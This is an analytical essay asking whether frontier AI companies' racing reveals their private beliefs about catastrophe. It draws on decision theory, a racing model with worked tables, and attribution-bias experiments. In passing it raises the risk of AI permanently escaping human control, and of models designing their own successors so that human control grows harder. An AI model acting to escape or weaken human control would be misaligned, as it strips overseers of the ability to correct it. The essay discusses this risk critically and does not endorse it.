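# Why racing to build advanced AI says little about whether developers fear catastrophe

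## What do people infer from the AI race, and why does it matter?

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Meta and several Chinese companies compete with them. Leaders of the main American developers have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. They are also building it about as fast as they can, and many observers conclude that they do not believe their own warnings.

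### The race and the warnings

Racing here means developing more capable frontier AI about as fast as money, chips and staff allow, in competition with others. Much of the effort goes into training runs, in which many thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Bigger runs have generally produced stronger models, so developers raise money to buy chips and to build or rent data centers for them. Once a model is trained, they release it, sell access to it and start on the next one. The pace can be very fast. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that within a week in early September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, said it had built an "automated research intern", and disclosed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.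 Anthropic was by then weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

The warnings predate most of these companies. In 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with a 38-page essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as a warning of civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly and well.

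Some leaders have gone further and put a number on the risk, called a "p(doom)". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of June 2025 collected several, and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported a later one from Amodei. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) added an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, known as alignment science. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reported that Altman has been warier of giving numbers.

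| Who | When | What the answer covers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | On record by June 2025 | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | On record by June 2025 | AI destroying the world | Up to 20% |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | The underlying risk of doom | "Actually pretty high", no number |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
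| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Human extinction within the next decade | Above 10% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | Whether extinction has a 10% chance | Did not know how anyone could make such an estimate; called the risk "unacceptable" |

These people are estimating different things. Amodei's range includes disasters that would leave survivors, while Hubinger's figure covers only extinction by a certain date. Both fall under catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. It is also unclear how firmly anyone holds these figures. Axios remarked that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe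 50%".

Still, the numbers are useful because they express belief as a matter of degree. Believing a warning, in this sense, means giving the feared event some probability, which can be well below half. Amodei pointed out that his own range also implies a 75 to 90% chance that the technology arrives and everything goes fine. Someone with that view can honestly say both that AI will probably go well and that it may ruin civilization. So when critics say that the leaders do not believe their warnings, the charge is useful only if it means that the leaders' private probabilities are far lower than their public ones.

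### The inference from racing

The economist Dean Baker (2026) writes in *The Big Whine* that if Musk, Altman and Amodei really fear that their AI could do something catastrophic, "there seems an obvious solution: shut the company down". He compares them to a fertilizer company that announces its product is a horrible carcinogen but keeps turning it out by the truckload.

The strongest form of the argument is that anyone who thought advanced AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction would not build it, so the developers who are building it do not think the risk is that high.

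The logic is valid, so the conclusion depends on the claim that a developer who feared catastrophe would stop. There are good reasons to believe that claim. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the chief executive and the chief executive's children, so selfishness alone should be enough to make a developer stop, however much money there was to be made. The claim also fits how people treat other dangers. In 2025, Axios asked readers whether they would board a plane at those odds, or build one and let others on. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar comparison with bridges. Engineers generally aim to keep the probability of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. A 10% risk is ten thousand times that, and an AI catastrophe would kill far more people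 than a bridge collapse.

Critics who doubt that AI leaders fear catastrophe explain the leaders' warnings in different ways. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, suspects the warnings are strategic. Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them kept to it. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) suggests that the moratorium may have had some other objective. *Making Sense of the Death Race* raises a subtler suspicion, that some executives "don't really quite believe what they're saying" because they accept the arguments in the abstract without expecting anything to happen to them or their families. It bases this partly on their tone, and finds no grief or horror in Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but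 that in the meantime there would be great companies.

Besides shallow belief, that companion points to habituation, excessive faith in pet solutions, and the thought that someone else will build the technology anyway. It also notes that inventors sometimes die from their own work, which is a problem for the strong form of the argument. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. The explosion alone does not show whether he misjudged the danger or accepted it.

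Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose when they could have chosen otherwise. A shopper who takes apples when pears cost the same presumably likes apples better. The argument from racing goes further and infers from a developer's actions how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is, which makes it a revealed-belief inference. To test it, suppose a worried developer gives catastrophe a 10% chance and an unworried developer gives it 0.1%. Baker's argument amounts to the claim that the real companies behave like the unworried developer, and it works only if a worried one would behave differently.

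### The charge that the warnings are marketing

People who doubt that AI leaders believe in the danger usually explain their repeated warnings as marketing. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, made a version of this argument after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 with a post accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) wrote that companies that want the largest valuations in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization.

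Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three versions of the charge: the warnings advertise the product, distract from harms that AI is already doing, or help bring about rules that only a few big, well-connected companies could satisfy. Alexander rejects all three, partly because the same people gave the same warnings before they had companies. Kayser-Bril favors the distraction version and compares AI executives to the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which answered evidence of present harm by asking for more research. On this account, AI executives respond to such evidence by talking about a larger future harm, while legislators lose interest in discrimination and deepfakes.

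Critics have interpreted offers of restraint the same way. When Amodei and others called for a slower pace in September 2026, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the real reason could be how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money.

Both charges rest on inferring what developers believe from their conduct and incentives, and Baker makes both in one essay. Together they can become hard to refute. A company that speeds up can be called greedy, one that offers to slow down can be called short of cash, and one that warns of disaster can be accused of courting investors. Each of these may be true in a given case. But if the profit motive explains speeding up and slowing down equally well, neither is much evidence for it.

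Serazio's version, that the warnings serve as part of the sale "intentional or not", is more careful than most because it is a claim about effects. A sincere warning can also impress investors, so a warning's commercial value doesn't show whether the speaker means it. Only the stronger version, that executives issue warnings they think are false because the warnings sell, is a claim about belief.

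### Insincere leaders, low risk, wrong conduct

People arguing about the race tend to conflate three claims: that the leaders are insincere, that the risk is low, and that the conduct is wrong. Only the first is about what anyone believes. The second depends on the technology, and the third is a moral question. None of the three follows from another, and people in the present debate hold them in different combinations.

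The science writer Philip Ball, for instance, doubts the risk but doesn't much doubt the developers' sincerity. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that Silicon Valley has promoted the myth of super-smart men with technologies beyond ordinary comprehension so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". US Vice President JD Vance criticizes the developers' conduct. In remarks quoted in Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), he told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," even though he said everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest and not cynical.

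People often go from thinking AI leaders are insincere about the danger to thinking the danger is small, without noticing that this is a separate step. They reason that the companies know their systems best, so if their leaders are calm enough to race, there can't be much to fear. But this takes two inferences, one from racing to a low private estimate of the risk, and another from that estimate to a low actual risk. The second relies on the judgment of executives with a fortune at stake, who are poor judges of the risk. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, another page of the book's online companion, says, "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real." People who don't run AI companies have also estimated the risk. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10%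 chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They could be wrong too, but OpenAI's release schedule isn't evidence that they are.

A developer that believes the risk of catastrophe is low may still be wrong to take it. About eight billion people are alive, so a 0.1% chance of killing them all amounts to eight million expected deaths. That chance is also a hundred times greater than the bridge engineers' limit.

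Wrong conduct is weak evidence of insincerity, because people often do things they know to be dangerous to others. Baker's fertilizer company illustrates this, though Baker may not have intended it to. We can easily imagine a manufacturer that keeps selling a product it knows causes cancer, and we would naturally call it wicked without supposing that it secretly thinks the product is safe. Sincerity can even strengthen the moral case against developers. The Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* applies only to developers who really believe their product is that dangerous.

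### Why the answer matters

Governments, rival developers and the public decide how seriously to take these companies' statements partly by guessing what the companies believe. When Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", many people saw it, according to Axios, as either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing ahead of the stock listing. Coxon's own post had by then drawn more than 110 million views.

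These guesses soon shaped policy positions in Washington. Donald Trump called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy", according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026). Despite what he conceded about Amodei, Vance called the companies' pursuit of regulation a "Trojan horse", Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. Senator Bernie Sanders treated the danger as real and proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the story of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false".

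Misjudging the leaders' sincerity would be harmful either way. Legislators who dismiss a sincere warning ignore people who see the strongest systems before anyone else does, while those who trust an insincere one could end up writing rules that mainly protect the companies already in front.

Sincerity probably matters more for offers of restraint than for warnings. A government can check a warning against outside researchers' opinions or tests of the systems, but a rival has to judge an offer to slow down before there is much to check. In mid-September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all endorsing a slower pace, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of them had named a model that would arrive later as a result. If a rival thinks the developer making the offer is unworried, it will see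 an attempt to lock in a lead and keep going. If it thinks the developer is worried, it has some reason to stop and talk, though it may still keep going if it expects a third company to build the technology anyway. Krueger's impression is that the chief executives are close to this last position, scared of what they are a few years from building and wanting something to step in and defuse the race, but generally not believing that anything will.

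## Why can a decision to race not reveal a belief about catastrophe by itself?

A shopper who chooses apples over pears knows what she will get either way, so her choice tells an onlooker about her tastes. It is harder to interpret the choice of a commuter who leaves home without an umbrella on a grey morning. He may expect the day to stay dry. He may also expect rain and not mind getting wet, or hate carrying an umbrella so much that he would leave it behind in almost any weather. His choice depends on both how likely he thinks rain is and how much he cares about the outcomes, so an onlooker who sees only that he has no umbrella can't tell which explanation is right.

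Racing to build advanced AI resembles the umbrella case, but with more unknowns. A developer's decision depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, how bad that would be, how good success would be, and what it expects others to do if it stays out. Several different combinations of beliefs and motives would lead to the same decision, so an observer can't tell from the decision alone which combination is behind it. Economists call this an identification problem.

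### Reading beliefs from bets

Decision theorists once hoped to infer people's beliefs from their choices. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1920s and 1930s defined a person's probability for an event by the odds at which the person would bet on it. Someone who will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains gives rain a probability of 30%. This method assumes we already know how much the person values money. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did roughly the reverse, using gambles with known odds to work out how much a person values the prizes.

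In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a person's probabilities and the values she places on outcomes from her choices. Suppose she can rank all possible acts, where an act is a list of what she would get in each state of the world. If her ranking satisfies certain consistency conditions, or axioms, she chooses as if she multiplied the value of each outcome by the probability of the state it comes in, added up the results and picked the act with the highest total. The theorem also appears to yield exactly one set of probabilities. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) describes this as a promise that an observer can identify people's beliefs from their choices, and explains why Savage's axioms don't fulfill it.

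The probabilities inferred from a person's bets are unique only if a given outcome is worth the same to her in every state of the world, and often it isn't. A bet on human extinction is an extreme case, because nobody would be alive to spend the winnings. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will be extinct by 2040 would still pay nothing for a ticket that pays a million dollars if it happens. An observer who applied the betting method literally would conclude that she gives extinction no chance.

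Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility, and Baccelli's proof that it defeats the method takes one line. Let p(s) be the person's probability for a state s, and u(x) the value she puts on an outcome x. Now pick any other set of probabilities r(s), as long as none of them is zero, and rescale the values in each state to make up for the change:

p(s) × u(x) = r(s) × [p(s) / r(s)] × u(x)

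If two descriptions of a person give the same probability times value for each outcome in every state, every act has the same total under both, so both predict the same choices. Suppose she is indifferent between winning a prize if some event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. The natural explanation is that she gives the event a 50% chance and values the prize equally either way, but she could also give it a one-in-three chance and value the prize twice as much if it happens. No choice among such bets would show which explanation is right.

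Two AI developers can make the same choices while holding very different beliefs about catastrophe. Suppose an unworried developer gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and counts it as a loss of 100 units, for an expected loss of 0.1. Another developer gives catastrophe a 10% chance but counts it as a loss of only 1 unit, so its expected loss is also 0.1. If the second developer values success slightly more (1.11 units against 1), it will choose exactly as the first does.

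Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, raised the objection privately with Savage, and the economist Jacques Drèze later printed the letter as an appendix to an essay on state-dependent preferences. Others looked for extra information that would make it possible to derive beliefs from choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, added what a person would prefer under a hypothetical set of probabilities, and required her actual preferences to be consistent with those. For an AI developer, this would mean finding out what it would do if it knew the chance of catastrophe was, say, 5%. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the inferred probabilities still depend on which hypothetical ones the observer picks, although a related set of axioms avoids that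 problem.

Another proposal relies on cases in which the person can influence the event. Suppose a homeowner will pay up to $500 to lower the chance of a fire by one percentage point. That payment measures how much she minds a fire, whatever she thought the chance was beforehand, and an observer who knows this can learn more about her beliefs from her other choices. Drèze and a co-author held that only cases like this can separate beliefs from values. Baccelli disagrees that only these cases can, but adds that the problem is no less embarrassing for the behavioral method than people had thought, and is more complicated. AI developers can also influence the event, by spending money on making their systems safer. But to measure how much a developer minds a catastrophe from that spending, an outsider would have to know how much safety the developer thinks it is buying.

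### One choice, several explanations

Savage's theorem also assumes an observer who can see the person's whole ranking of possible acts. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, calls that a thought experiment, because researchers usually see each person make one choice from one set of options. That choice gives them even less evidence about the person's beliefs than the whole ranking would.

Manski illustrates this with the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. One player, the proposer, offers to share a sum of money with another, who can accept or reject the offer. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six imaginary proposers. Each either wants as much money as possible or cares equally about both players' payoffs,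 and each holds one of three views about how likely the other player is to accept. With $12 to share, they would offer these amounts:

| What the proposer cares about | Expects even a tiny offer to have a 50% chance, and half to be certain of acceptance | Expects the chance to rise from zero to certainty at half | Expects the chance to rise from zero to certainty only at the full sum |
|---|---|---|---|
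| Own money | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Both payoffs equally | $6 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six proposers offer $6, an even split, but two of those four are purely selfish and offer half only because they fear the other player will reject anything less. An experimenter who sees a $6 offer therefore can't tell whether the proposer is fair or just afraid of rejection. Among these six, an offer of $3 or $8 would reveal the motive. Similarly, developers who fear catastrophe and developers who don't may both race, so the decision to race doesn't by itself show what a developer believes.

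Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski finds this assumption implausible in many cases and shows that it can badly mislead researchers. For example, young people deciding whether to go to college may or may not consider their own ability when estimating what they would earn. If they don't, a researcher who assumes they do may conclude that they aren't interested in earnings at all.

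Critics of the AI companies reason in the opposite direction. They assume they know what the leaders value (nobody would risk everyone's life for money) and infer from that what the leaders must believe. A mistake about values distorts their conclusion, just as a mistake about expectations distorts the researcher's.

Philosophers have made a more general version of this point against revealed preference theory, the view that preferences are just patterns in people's choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, lists the "argument from belief" as one of the two most common objections to it. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Hausman agrees that economic theories should be testable, but thinks they can still refer to states of mind that nobody can observe. The need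 to refer to beliefs is especially plain in game theory, where a player's best move usually depends on what the player believes the others will do, as it does in a race between AI companies.

Choices can reveal beliefs under the right conditions. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) prove that in a certain kind of model of decisions over time, the frequencies of people's choices are enough to recover both their expectations and their preferences. They apply the method to women's decisions about paid work, using a large American household survey. The method requires many people making comparable choices, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and the conditions under which each decides to race have stayed much the same since it started.

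Manski proposes asking people how likely they think various outcomes are. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly used surveys to ask people the chance that they will lose their job, become a victim of crime or die by a certain age. Manski also suggests letting people answer with a range if they can't settle on one number. AI leaders' p(doom) figures are answers of this kind, and Shane Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is more or less a range. But a survey respondent has little to gain by exaggerating the chance of losing a job, while an AI executive who gives a number in public has investors, regulators and potential recruits listening. Anyone who turned to conduct because the executives' words seemed suspect would then have to rely on those words again.

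### The racing condition

Writing the decision down as a formula shows what an outsider would have to know. Suppose a developer can either build advanced AI or abstain. If it builds, it thinks there is a probability p_self of a catastrophe, which would cost it L. If there is no catastrophe, it gains V. V and L cover everything the developer cares about, which may include money and fame as well as other people's lives. The expected value of racing is:

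(1 − p_self)V − p_self·L

If the developer abstains, it thinks that a rival will build the technology anyway with probability q, and that the rival would then cause a catastrophe with probability p_rival. Assume that a rival's success is worth nothing to the developer. The expected value of abstaining is then:

−q·p_rival·L

Racing looks better than abstaining when the racing value is higher, which gives the racing condition:

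(1 − p_self)V > (p_self − q·p_rival)L

The left side is the expected gain from success. The right side is the loss from a catastrophe, multiplied by the risk the developer *adds* by racing. Any risk that would exist without the developer cancels out.

This model is crude. It assumes that a developer that races always gets there first, that its decision has no effect on its rivals, and that it can't choose to go at half speed. It also assumes that the developer acts on its own estimates, though investors may push it to race or it may never have thought the matter through. Making the model more realistic would mostly add more unknowns. At most, racing shows that the inequality holds by the developer's own estimates. That inequality has five unknowns (p_self, p_rival, q, V and L). Only the ratio of V to L matters, but that still leaves four.

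Baker's argument that a frightened company would shut down assumes values for some of the unknowns. Suppose nobody else would build the technology, so q is 0, and a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, so V is 1 and L is 100. The developer will then race only if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 101, or just under 1%. On those assumptions Baker is right, and anyone who races has little or no fear of catastrophe. The table keeps L at 100 and changes the other assumptions.

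| Developer | p_self | p_rival | q | V | Left side | Right side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unworried, nobody else would build | 0.001 | – | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 | Race |
| Worried, nobody else would build | 0.1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | Abstain |
| Worried, an equally risky rival almost certainly would | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Race |
| Worried, a rival twice as dangerous might | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Race |
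| Worried, nobody else would build, but success is worth far more | 0.1 | – | 0 | 12 | 10.8 | 10 | Race |

The worried developer abstains in only one of its four rows. If it thinks a rival would be exactly as risky as itself, it races once q exceeds 0.91, because the catastrophe is then nearly as likely without it. Abstaining would give up the gains from success and barely reduce the risk. This weakens the argument that selfishness alone should make a frightened executive stop, because stopping protects the executive's children only to the extent that it makes the catastrophe less likely.

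When the rival is twice as dangerous, an even chance that it will build is more than enough for the developer to go ahead. The developer's risk from building is 10%, the same as its risk from abstaining (half of 20%), so the right side is zero. L then does not affect the decision, and the developer would go ahead even if it thought a catastrophe a million times worse. In one published model of the race, the size of the catastrophe also does not affect the decision.

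In the last row, the developer has no rivals. It thinks it could safely stop and believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, but it races anyway because it wants what success would bring. A developer with no rivals will take this gamble when the value of success, V, is greater than p_self / (1 − p_self) times the loss from catastrophe, L. At 10%, V has to be more than a ninth of L, or about 11.1 when L is 100. At the 25% that Dario Amodei gave in September 2025, V has to be more than a third of L.

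Those thresholds are demanding if V is a fortune and L is everybody's death. They are much less demanding for someone who expects advanced AI to cure most diseases and end poverty. They may even be easy to meet for a selfish executive who thinks the technology could add centuries to his life, since he will otherwise die within a few decades. Similarly, a patient who accepts a 10% risk of death from an operation usually does so because it could do a great deal of good, and nobody infers that the patient secretly thinks it's safe. The patient risks only one life and has agreed to it, while a developer gambles with everyone else's. That difference is a strong reason to condemn the developer, but it isn't evidence of the odds the developer has in mind.

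Abstaining is also ambiguous, because a company could stay out of the race while believing that the danger is tiny. If a developer has no rivals and counts a catastrophe as 10,000 times as bad as success is good, it will abstain even when it puts the chance of catastrophe at only 0.1%. Its expected loss is 10, which outweighs a near-certain gain of 1.

A developer that weighs its options as the model describes and then races can't hold all three of these beliefs: that catastrophe has a 10% chance, that nobody else would build the technology, and that success is worth less than a ninth of the potential loss. It must reject at least one, and the decision to race fits equally well with rejecting any of them, though critics assume that it rejects the 10%.

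### How much evidence racing provides

Worried developers may well race less often than unworried ones. If so, a decision to race is some evidence that a developer is unworried, and how strong that evidence is depends on how much less often worried developers race.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 worried developers would race, and 95 of 100 unworried ones would too. Of the 175 that race, 80 are worried, or about 46%. An observer who initially gave a developer a 50% chance of being worried should therefore lower that to about 46% on learning that it races. Of the 25 that abstain, 20 are worried, so learning that a developer abstains should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

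Statisticians summarize this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is. For racing, the ratio of worried to unworried is 80 to 95, or 0.84. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way, so racing is slight evidence that the developer isn't worried. For abstaining, the ratio is 20 to 5, or 4, which is much stronger evidence, this time that the developer is worried. But abstaining is much harder to observe, because people who decide that starting an AI company would be too dangerous don't usually announce it.

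The critics' conclusion follows if hardly any worried developers would race. If nearly all unworried developers would race but only 5 in 100 worried ones would, learning that a developer races should lower the chance that it is worried from 50% to about 5%. If 40 in 100 worried developers would race, the chance falls only to about 30%. So people who disagree about what racing reveals are disagreeing about how a worried developer would behave, which depends on what it thinks about its rivals and the benefits of success. Repeating that nobody would build something they thought could kill everyone doesn't settle the disagreement, because that is the point in dispute.

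A ratio of 0.84 is close to 1, so observers' beliefs will change little. An observer who was 80% sure that a developer was worried, perhaps because its leaders had been warning about AI since before they had a company, should still be 77% sure after seeing it race, and one who started at 20% should end up at 17%.

More racing by the same developer doesn't add much evidence either. If a fear of rivals led a worried developer to race last year, it will probably do so again this year, so another model release does little to show that the developer isn't worried. Five racing companies also don't provide five separate pieces of evidence, because each company's racing gives the others a reason to think that the technology is coming anyway. An action that would set back an unworried developer much more than a worried one would be better evidence than any amount of racing.

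### Why racing looks like stronger evidence than it is

Racing is weak evidence of what developers believe about catastrophe, yet many people find it convincing. This may be partly because people tend to infer attitudes from conduct even when they know the person was under pressure to act that way. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1960s.

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. Some read a defense of Castro and others a criticism. According to the exam question printed above the essay, the writer had either been assigned a side or been free to choose one. The students estimated the writer's true attitude by answering ten questions, which gave a total score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favor).

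When the writer had chosen a side, the students naturally took the essay at face value, giving the defender of Castro an average of 59.62 and the critic 17.38. When the instructor had assigned the side, the essay was apparently very weak evidence of the writer's own view, so the two scores should have been close together. The gap shrank, but the students still gave the defender 44.10 and the critic 22.87.

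Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had misunderstood the situation, so they repeated the experiment with 97 students and a college debate in place of the exam. They had some of the students first write a speech on an assigned side to see what it was like, but this made no systematic difference. Students rated the pro-Castro attitudes of debaters assigned to defend Castro at 41.33 and of those assigned to attack him at 23.74, even though they recognized that the debaters had little choice. A third experiment used tape-recorded speeches about racial segregation, with speakers working from a list of ready-made arguments. Listeners again inferred speakers' attitudes from speeches whose side the speakers hadn't chosen.

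The students also disagreed most about the writers who had to defend Castro, an unpopular position at the time. In the first two experiments, their guesses about these writers tended to follow their own opinions of Castro. This is only suggestive, because Jones and Harris had few students in each of these groups and the third experiment didn't clearly repeat the pattern. If the pattern does hold, people who think AI is harmless might also be quicker to decide that its developers agree with them.

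Psychologists now call the general tendency correspondence bias, and it has held up in large-scale testing. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated a later version of the experiment with 7,197 people, who read an essay for or against the death penalty and then learned that the writer hadn't chosen the side. Readers rated the writer's own view on a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favor), and the average was 10.98 for the favorable essay and 4.45 for the opposing one. That difference is very large for social psychology, where many well-known results have shrunk or disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments.

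Readers who infer something about a writer's beliefs from an assigned essay may not be biased. In *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue that this inference would be wrong only if practically everyone would write what the instructor asked for. In a 1980 study, only about 67% of students complied when a researcher told them to write in favor of a controversial university policy. If someone who hates Castro might refuse to defend him, then an essay defending him is some evidence that the writer doesn't hate him. In their model, readers should ignore the essay almost completely only when more than 98% of people would comply. They also cite a 1995 rerun of the Castro experiment in which participants expected about 85% of writers to comply, and inferred about as much from the essays as that expectation justified.

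Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, sets out two conditions that must both hold for an assigned essay to carry no information about its writer's beliefs. The instructor must have assigned the sides without regard to what the writers thought, and the pressure to comply must have been equally strong whatever they thought. Readers who infer a belief from the essay may doubt one of these conditions, but they still seem to get the wrong answer. When researchers had real participants write essays on assigned sides, readers' guesses about the writers' beliefs were closer to the positions in the essays than to what the writers said they believed. Jennings therefore suspects that readers reason well enough but start from mistaken assumptions about how people behave under pressure.

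The experiments may also exaggerate the effect, since most of them force readers to guess. Park (2018) let Korean participants answer that they couldn't judge the writer's attitude accurately. More of them gave this answer if the writer had no choice, and those who did made no inference from the essay. But even when the writer had no choice, over half of the participants thought they could judge accurately, and they inferred the attitude the essay expressed.

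AI developers don't meet either of Jennings's conditions. No instructor told Sam Altman or Elon Musk to start an AI company, and people who were more frightened than they were may have decided against it. Competition probably also has less influence on a worried developer than on an unworried one, which has no reason to hesitate. So it's reasonable to infer something about a company's beliefs from its decision to race, but it's a mistake to infer too much by underestimating how many worried people would do the same in its position. Jennings suspects readers of making this mistake about essay writers. It is probably easier to make about executives, because the students at Duke could read the instructor's orders at the top of the page, while someone watching an AI company sees its product launches and has to guess what its leaders think their rivals will do and what they hope to gain.

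## What does racing show if a developer thinks AI will be built anyway?

A developer that expects a rival to build advanced AI anyway (a high q in the racing condition) may think that stopping would give up the benefits and prevent very little harm. People who now run AI companies were making a similar argument before OpenAI existed, and it's a common answer to why anyone would build a technology they fear.

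### Altman's email and Anthropic's essay

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from public court records. Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later, according to *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, Altman sent a plan for what eventually became OpenAI, in which a foundation would own the technology and safety would be "a first-class requirement".

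Altman's public warning about superhuman machine intelligence dates from the same year, so he was saying that he feared AI and that it was inevitable at about the same time. His email to Musk is better evidence of what he thought than most of his later statements, because it was private and there was no company yet to promote. But it was still a pitch to a rich man who was worried about what Google might do with AI, and the argument that AI couldn't be stopped, followed by a plan to build it, suited Musk well.

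The email gives no reasons for the "almost definitely not", and no timeline. Someone can be sure that humanity will develop advanced AI eventually and still think it would take another twenty years if the most eager developers held back.

Anthropic made a narrower argument in a June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The essay reports that the company's models already write most of its code and may one day design their own successors, which could make it harder for people to keep control. Favaro and Clark think slowing down would probably be good if it gave the world more time to prepare. But they write that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. If the least cautious developers used the time to catch up, everyone might be less safe. Anthropic expects it would slow down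 or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

A global pause would be hard to verify, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, adds that a pause would need Beijing's agreement, and that the word "China" never appears in the essay's discussion of the problem.

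Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, whereas Anthropic claims only that it can't stop other developers by stopping its own work. It calls fully self-improving AI "not inevitable" and wants to help develop ways to verify a joint pause. So its q is high for now, but it thinks governments and companies could lower it. Anthropic has also written the belief that others will build AI anyway into its own rules. Dawn reported that in February 2026 the company weakened a promise to withhold potentially dangerous AI, so that the promise no longer applied when competitors had nearly caught up.

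### A race in which the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows how far this reasoning can go. Tan, a finance researcher, models two players who could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do. He mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the same algebra applies to companies and to more than two players.

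Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability 1 − p the system does what its makers intend and is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader the rest. With probability p it causes a catastrophe that costs each player L. The leader can therefore expect:

(1 − S)(1 − p)V − pL − I

The follower can expect:

S(1 − p)V − pL

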